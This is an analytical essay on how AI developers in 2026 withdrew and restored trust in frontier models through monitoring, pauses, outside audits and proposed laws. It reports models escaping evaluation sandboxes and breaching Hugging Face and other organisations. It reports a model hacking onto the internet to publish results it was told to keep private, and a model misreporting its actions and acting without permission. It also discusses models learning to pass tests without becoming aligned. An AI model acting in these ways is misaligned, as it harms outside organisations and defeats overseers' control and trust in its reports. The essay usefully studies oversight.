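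The monitoring rules contain the clearest provision for withdrawing trust. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

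Under these rules, an hour can pass before anyone gives an order to stop. OpenAI's control room can then carry out the order in 35 seconds, about 1% of that time. Faster detection would therefore help much more than a faster shutdown, especially against agents that can do a lot in an hour.

### A test of confidence in containment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards so that the test would show everything they could do. This is good practice for elicitation, but it left the barriers around the models to provide most of the protection. Nobody published an estimate of how likely those barriers were to hold, but running the test implied a good deal of confidence in them.

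OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's database contained the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* identifies the models as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to an aeroplane that crashes during a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers.

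OpenAI was also slow to realise what had happened. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. By then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. A rule for withdrawing trust can't work until the people who would apply it know that something has gone wrong.

OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It isolated untrusted code more strictly, reduced standing access rights, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and extended monitoring to much more of its models' tool use.

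Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu news agency. Meta also reported a model reaching real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A misconfigured test is a more ordinary failure than a model breaking through a barrier, but it is no better for the organisations affected.

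Suppose that at the start of the year, before these incidents, each of the three companies had been 95% confident that none of its tests would reach an outside organisation. If that confidence was well calibrated and their failures were independent, the probability of all three failing that year would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. This overstates the surprise, because the example includes only companies that failed and they may have made the same kinds of mistake. Even so, 95% confidence in the barriers of early 2026 looks much too high.

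The September escape tested OpenAI's containment again. About a month after the company announced stricter controls on 18 August, a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. This did far less harm than the July attack, but it happened while the company was concentrating on containment, so the repairs did not justify returning to the old level of confidence.

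### What the companies gave up

In the first withdrawal of trust in 2026, OpenAI suspended access to the model its employees had been using for long tasks. Transformer reports that the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and published them. OpenAI later restored limited access.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then assessed each workload before letting it resume. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and used smaller runs to check its safeguards and collect evidence of alignment, Help Net Security reports. The large run resumed on 28 August.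 This is a fairly clear case of trust being withdrawn and restored in steps, since the company had to use smaller runs to justify resuming its most valuable experiment.

In September OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and then decided, for reasons unrelated to an escape, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's newsletter, thezvi, the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

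OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of evaluations working as intended, because a bad result changed the company's plans before the public was exposed to the model. But OpenAI kept the base model and hopes to train it further for later versions of GPT-6. If a later version passes, whether that result deserves trust will depend on how OpenAI achieved it.

To see why, suppose that half of all candidate models are misaligned, and that the tests catch 80% of those and never fail an aligned one. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is then

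(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

Now suppose the developer trains its next candidates on the failures the tests found, and this teaches some of them to pass without changing what they are inclined to do. If the tests now catch only 20% of misaligned models, the chance rises to 44%, even though the tests and the passing score look the same.

Paul Christiano warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that using each failure to find the underlying problem can work, but he compares patching one symptom after another to sitting on a time bomb. A developer can guard against merely patching symptoms by keeping some tests out of training and by explaining what caused a failure before trying again.

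Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, although no failure had prompted it to. It wanted the time to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Small-scale research continues, and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its improvements are insufficient by January.

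An extension would be fairly good evidence that the start depends on safety work rather than a set date. Outsiders would learn less from a start in January, since a company would begin then whether it had finished the work or lost patience.

Both companies kept releasing models while promising to slow down. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month it announced the delay. Anthropic has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker, which also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

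### Promises that change

Before 2026, many companies had promised to withdraw trust under stated conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if worrying abilities emerge before the company can put safeguards in place. Anthropic removed such a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As described in the previous section, OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

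Revising a commitment isn't always a bad sign. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should treat their early commitments like the first version of a product, to be released, faulted and improved. Because the research needed for polished rules could easily take decades, he expected companies to revise their frameworks often. He suggested that critics look at how often companies do this and whether they eventually answer the open questions they list.

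That is a reasonable defence of a company that changes a threshold because it has learned something about its models. It doesn't cover a change that depends on what competitors do, because a model is no less dangerous when a rival is close behind. The company can reply that pausing would achieve little if the rival went on to build an equally dangerous model. This may be true, and it is a serious argument against pausing. But if the threshold depends on what rivals do, the public can no longer tell from the company's promise how much risk it will accept.

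Anthropic did, however, delay its next model by six weeks, nine months after dropping the pledge, and OpenAI's clause did not stop it from halting its own training for 11 days. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said the halt set it back against competitors. These voluntary pauses show that both companies will give up something for safety, but they were too short to be good evidence of what either company would do if the necessary work took a year and a competitor carried on.

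### What outsiders can add

A company that evaluates its own model has an incentive to pass it, because the company bears the consequences if the model fails. Outsiders can help by checking whether the company follows its own rules and by having the power to stop it when it doesn't. Most arrangements in 2026 provide some outside checking but don't give outsiders the power to stop the company.

Amodei's first essay on pacing, published in September 2026, proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him describing the evaluators as people who check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether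 a company does what it claims. They would have permanent access, much like an employee's, and would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product.

OpenAI's pilot has some of these features. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

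Apollo's terms, which thezvi reproduces, let OpenAI redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

These terms are better than those outside testers usually had, when they received a finished model for a few days. But employees are often the first to know that daily practice differs from a written rule. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.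 If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Readers of an audit need to know how much the company could have hidden from the auditor. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels in 2026 to make this explicit. Their four levels run from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. An auditor who reported finding no problem would also state the level of assurance behind that finding. A four-month assessment in which the company approves most conversations with staff belongs nearer the bottom of such a scale than the top, even if the assessors are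 excellent.

A high level of assurance still doesn't give the auditor any power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing agency, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on the agency's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

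Courts may become another way to withdraw trust. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Zvi reports that Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to stop development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its guardrails. These are allegations and requests. Courts can also take several months to decide, so they cannot replace staff who have to react within 30 minutes.

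### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that laws do what voluntary promises have not. Mynavi News sets out five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- They would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it, and to disclose serious incidents.
- A government body, or third parties it approves, would test and audit the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could follow a set procedure to block its release, or its training and use inside the company.
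- Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
- A model with much greater capabilities could not help to improve its successors for about 60 to 90 days, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capabilities, and the authorities could block training or deployment if a model did not meet them.

The federal rules would be a minimum in most areas, so states could set stricter ones. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the new rules.

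Someone outside OpenAI would thus be able to say no at each of the three stages in its scheme. In June, Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing and a power to block models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His proposal also included a system to rate and assign evaluators, meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

The waiting period is the most original of the five. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The table shows why the comparison fits, giving the number of model generations per year if developers start building each model only after the wait for the last one ends.

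| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

When new generations arrive slowly, a 14-day wait makes little difference. If AI systems eventually did most of the research and needed only a week per generation, a 90-day wait would reduce 52 generations a year to fewer than four. The limit therefore has the most effect in the situation Amodei fears. But it doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, and developers could keep working with older models during the wait.

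The wait also gives people time to learn, but it doesn't settle what they should conclude from what they learn. Business Standard points out that no common method exists for determining whether a model can safely help train its successor. Without one, an agency would have no clear basis for extending the wait, and most models would probably go ahead on the first permitted day.

### Critics on both sides

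Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks these waits are too short. In Common Dreams he argues that the industry could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, and that nothing in the proposal would prevent a dramatic acceleration. A 90-day wait would still allow four generations a year, which could add up to a lot of progress if each brought a large improvement. Christiano would probably slow development now, while people build the security and institutions needed to slow it more later.

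Zvi supports the principles but doubts they would constrain companies in practice. A law can require a risk report, but a company could meet every formal requirement while revealing little. He cites Anthropic, which wrote a compliance framework for a California law separate from the policy it actually works from. Charlie Bullock, whose complaint about Anthropic's lobbying appeared earlier, expects the company to keep opposing strong safety laws. He suggests testing this by writing a bill that contains Amodei's principles and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

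Other critics think the proposals go too far. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for slowing releases but not development, as with medicines. Drug companies may create dangerous compounds in the laboratory but must pass strict tests before giving them to patients. The main difficulty with this comparison is that AI models can leave the laboratory by themselves, as some did in the July attack. Rules that began at release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

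Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He also expects the rules to protect incumbents, because only companies with many lawyers could afford to comply. The set procedure for blocking a model answers part of the first objection, since an official would have to give reasons that a court could review. The second is harder to dismiss, because the companies asking for these rules are also best able to comply with them. The thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would at least exempt small developers, as they cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending.

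The sceptics in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* expect new risks to closely resemble old ones and to require less sweeping measures than either side believes. The response to the July attack partly supports them, because any company would isolate code, cut access rights and keep better logs after a serious intrusion. But those measures would not have revealed that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own actions. OpenAI learned that from its alignment tests.
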